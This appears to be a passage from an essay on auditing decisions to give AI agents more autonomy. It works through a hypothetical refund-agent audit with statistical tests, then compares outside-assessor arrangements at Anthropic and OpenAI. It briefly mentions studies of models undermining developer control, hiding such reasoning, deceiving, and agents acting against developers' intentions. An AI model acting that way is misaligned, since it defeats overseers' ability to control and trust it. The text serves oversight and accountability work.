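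| | Granted | Refused | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-backlog weeks | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| Low-backlog weeks | 9 | 11 | 45% |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if backlog made no difference. If the 27 grants were distributed at random among the 40 requests, the high-backlog weeks would get 18 or more about 0.3% of the time. The low-backlog weeks would get that many equally often, so *p* is about 0.006. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, and so is the evidence, because the files were equally strong. The manager was more willing to grant requests in high-backlog weeks, but how much more is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the 45-point gap runs from roughly 16 to 65 points.

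The grants may still be right, because a backlog also raises the value of delegation. The refund agent breaks even at an error rate of 0.67% when an hour of the clerk's time is worth $24. If customers are waiting and the hour is worth $48, the break-even rate doubles to 1.33%. If an agent's error rate could be as high as 1%, the manager might be right to refuse the request in a quiet week and grant it in a busy one, on the same evidence. It is also possible that the manager refused too many requests in quiet weeks.

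The auditor can look for signs that the manager weighed the backlog instead of giving in to it. A manager who weighed it would mostly approve borderline requests whose possible losses were small, mention the backlog in the record, and let the grants end when the queue cleared. The value of the clerk's time does little to justify the decisions if the 18 grants include permission to delete customer records, or if a grant for a two-week rush is still active after six months.

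Holding the evidence equal is hard because the same backlog that makes a manager eager to delegate can also make the agent's record look cleaner, since a busy clerk may correct less. The Virginia sentencing study found a gap between Black and White defendants with equal risk scores, but as Lumbroso explains, the scores also differed by race. Black defendants were ten percentage points less likely to count as low-risk than White defendants with the same recommended sentence. Comparing people with equal scores can't reveal a problem in the scores, so the auditor should rate the files on checks that didn't depend on the busy clerk.

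Several other things can spoil the test:

- **Small numbers.** If there had been only 20 requests, with 9 of 10 granted in busy weeks and 4 of 10 in quiet ones, the gap would be wider but *p* would be about 0.06.
- **Missing refusals.** Suppose the manager gave 8 of the 11 quiet-week refusals in conversation and nobody wrote them down. The file would show 18 of 20 against 9 of 12, and *p* would be about 0.34.
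- **Self-selected requests.** People who expect a refusal in quiet weeks may ask only when their case is very strong, or wait for a busy week. Either habit can distort the comparison, and a request that nobody made leaves no record.
- **Requests that belong together.** If most of the busy-week requests came from one project, the manager may have made one decision and repeated it. The test would count it many times.
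- **Too many comparisons.** An auditor who tests backlogs, deadlines and staff shortages separately, each at the 5% level, has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. It is better to choose the main comparison in advance.

### Would an independent panel decide the same way?

For each request, the auditor gives a file to three people who took no part in the decision. The file contains the evidence and the company's figures for the cost of an error and of an hour's labor, but leaves out who made the request, how long the queue was and what the approver decided. Each person decides alone whether to grant the request. The auditor includes some requests that the approver refused, so that the three people can't assume the answer was yes.

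High agreement between graders can say little about how well they grade. In Jarmak's example, two graders each pass 90 of 100 items and agree on 90 of them, but we would expect them to agree on 82 by chance. If both graders pass everything, they agree perfectly, but nobody learns whether either would notice a bad item.

Altered files make the test more informative. Lumbroso's test for decision records pairs a change that should matter with one that shouldn't. For the refund agent, one copy of the file could show eight errors in 1,000 refunds instead of two, and another could change only the store's name. Panelists who approve the copy with eight errors aren't reading carefully, and those who change their decision because of the store's name are either inconsistent or using an unstated reason.

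If the panel agrees with a grant, the evidence was good enough to justify it, but the approver may still have decided without reading it. If the panel disagrees, the approver may have known something that the file leaves out, or may accept more risk than the panel does. When METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February, it released both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to the report, and explained the differences. A company should likewise keep its panel's first verdict if the manager later supplies more evidence, because the first verdict is based on what the approver had when making the decision.

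The auditor can test the approver more directly by placing a request with weakened evidence in their ordinary queue, with an engineer ready to block the change if it is approved. This seeded check comes closest to showing whether worse evidence would have led the approver to refuse. However, it shows how the approver decides now, which may differ from how they decided a year ago.

### Did anyone reopen the grant when its condition came true?

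For each grant, the auditor uses the original data to check whether the reversal condition has been met. If it has, the auditor checks whether anyone reopened the grant, and how soon. When a team gives up a convenient permission because its own rule requires it, that is one of the strongest signs that the team follows its evidence, since it loses something useful by doing so.

If nobody reopened the grant, the auditor first has to confirm that people were doing the monthly checks, because without them nobody would know whether the condition for reopening it had been met. A condition can also be too extreme to ever be met, or too vague for anyone to tell whether it has been. A prompt review in October is only indirect evidence about a decision made in June, because the people in charge may have changed.

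METR, an outside organization, has done something similar at Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined whether the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A company can therefore be right about a risk and still miss its own warning sign. For the review, METR had a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data.

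### An audit of the refund agent

Suppose an auditor applies all this to the refund agent a year after the strong record. In this hypothetical, the head of payment risk authorized auto-approve on June 10. The vendor replaced the model in August, and the head of payment risk renewed the authorization on December 9, at the height of the holiday rush.

| Check | June grant | December renewal |
|---|---|---|
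| Settings against records | The setting changed on June 10, as recorded | Nobody logged the new model |
| Evidence first | Checks finished June 4, and the approver opened the results June 8 | The renewal cites the June results, which concern the old model |
| Independent panel | All three panelists approve, and all refuse a copy with eight errors | All three refuse, because nobody has tested the new model |
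| Reversal condition | A third error would have meant refusal, and the checkers found two | October's check found three errors, but the clerk didn't return |

The June result was so close that the auditor asks whether the checkers disagreed about any refund. They had discussed one late return, and their notes cite a written extension that allowed it. In October, the refunds manager, whose budget benefits from auto-approve, reclassified one of the three errors as the customer's fault, reducing the count to two.

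The other two tests need more decisions, so the auditor looks at 12 other requests that the head of payment risk decided during the year. The approver granted five of the six requests for agents with error limits below the break-even rate, and one of the other six. That suggests the approver pays attention to evidence, though *p* is about 0.08. The approver also granted four of six requests in busy weeks and two of six in quiet ones (*p* is about 0.57). There are too few requests for the auditor to tell whether workload matters, or to match them on the strength of their evidence.

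The auditor concludes that the June grant was probably earned. The approver had good evidence, opened it before deciding, and refused most requests with weaker records. The manager wanted to save labor, but said so and compared the saving with the losses. Nobody can prove that a third error would have led to a refusal in June, but the approver's other decisions make it likely.

The December renewal was unsupported. It relied on evidence about a model no longer running, and the company explained away a result that should have ended the permission. Three errors in a monthly check would be rare for an agent that still got only 0.2% of refunds wrong, so the company should have investigated October's result even if it was bad luck. The holiday rush may explain the renewal, but the auditor should report this only as a possibility because the workload test was inconclusive.

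The finding doesn't show that the new model is worse, and bringing back a clerk who misses most errors would cost more than it saved. The auditor therefore recommends a lower ceiling until someone has checked 1,000 refunds handled by the current model. In future, somebody who doesn't benefit from auto-approve should decide what counts as an error.

### Who should do the audit?

The refunds team knows its settings best and could compare them with the records every month with little effort. But it shouldn't judge its own motives, and it may unintentionally make its own tests too easy, as local staff seem to have done at American airports.

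Internal auditors are a better choice for the five tests. They can get staffing figures, messages and the approver's other decisions, and they don't depend on the refunds budget. But they still work for the company, and if its executives have promised investors that agents will cut costs, an internal auditor may hesitate to report that managers granted autonomy without evidence. Reporting to the board instead of those executives would help.

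Outside auditors have less reason to protect anyone, but they see only what the company lets them see, and a firm that hopes for repeat business may be reluctant to offend its client. They are most useful when giving an agent unjustified autonomy could harm people who have no say in the company. A wrong refund mostly costs the retailer its own money, so internal audit is probably enough. The case for outside auditors is stronger at AI developers, where a failure could affect people far beyond the company.

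### What outside assessors can see and publish

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explains that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets evaluators examine the material and report their conclusions. It also says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

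EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR employees have company equipment, office space and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture among the categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

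For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had a broader right to redact, which covered any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment about what that evidence means.

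SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. The essay came out a month before the October terms, which protect METR's right to publish but don't settle the objection about social ties. Those ties could matter even more in an audit of motives, where an assessor may have to write that someone they know approved a grant of autonomy in order to save time.

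OpenAI announced its own program in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the program falls short of Altman's promise.

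The terms differ between assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe two of the arrangements, and Mowshowitz quotes further terms from Apollo:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
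| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models, plus selected evaluations and transcripts |
| Redaction | Anthropic may require it in predefined categories | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
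| Other limits on publication | No veto by Anthropic | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what employees said | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the assessor may disclose about the limits | Whether it thinks a redaction is justified | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

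Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. An unredacted copy of Transluce's findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is a useful protection because it lets people with authority over the company read the parts withheld from the public.

The restriction on publishing what employees say would seriously hinder an audit of autonomy grants. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager switched off an approval step because everyone was tired of it. Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it some other way. It could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how that limited its conclusions, but readers wouldn't learn why the autonomy was granted.

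### Do these assessments cover decisions to widen permissions?

None of the published scopes for outside reviews at OpenAI explicitly covers decisions to give agents more autonomy. Apollo will examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception. According to Mowshowitz, METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and probably test its monitoring again, while Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

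METR's role at Anthropic is broader. Сизов reports that it covers the company's practices as well as its risks and incidents, and that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. METR could probably ask why Anthropic widened an agent's permissions, but the published terms don't require it to.

There is a good argument for including the question. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the risk often comes as much from how a company runs and supervises a model as from the model itself. How a company decides to remove an approval step is part of that supervision. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. A company could therefore invite an audit by making a claim specific enough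 to be proven false, such as "Since June, nobody here has given an agent more autonomy without first testing the version in use."

Published examples are lacking. METR's list of updates through November 5, 2026 includes tests of agent monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI and several reviews of risk reports, but no title describes an audit of why a company gave its agents more autonomy. The closest is probably METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assesses the risk that those agents act against their developers' intentions, not whether evidence or convenience led the companies to trust them.
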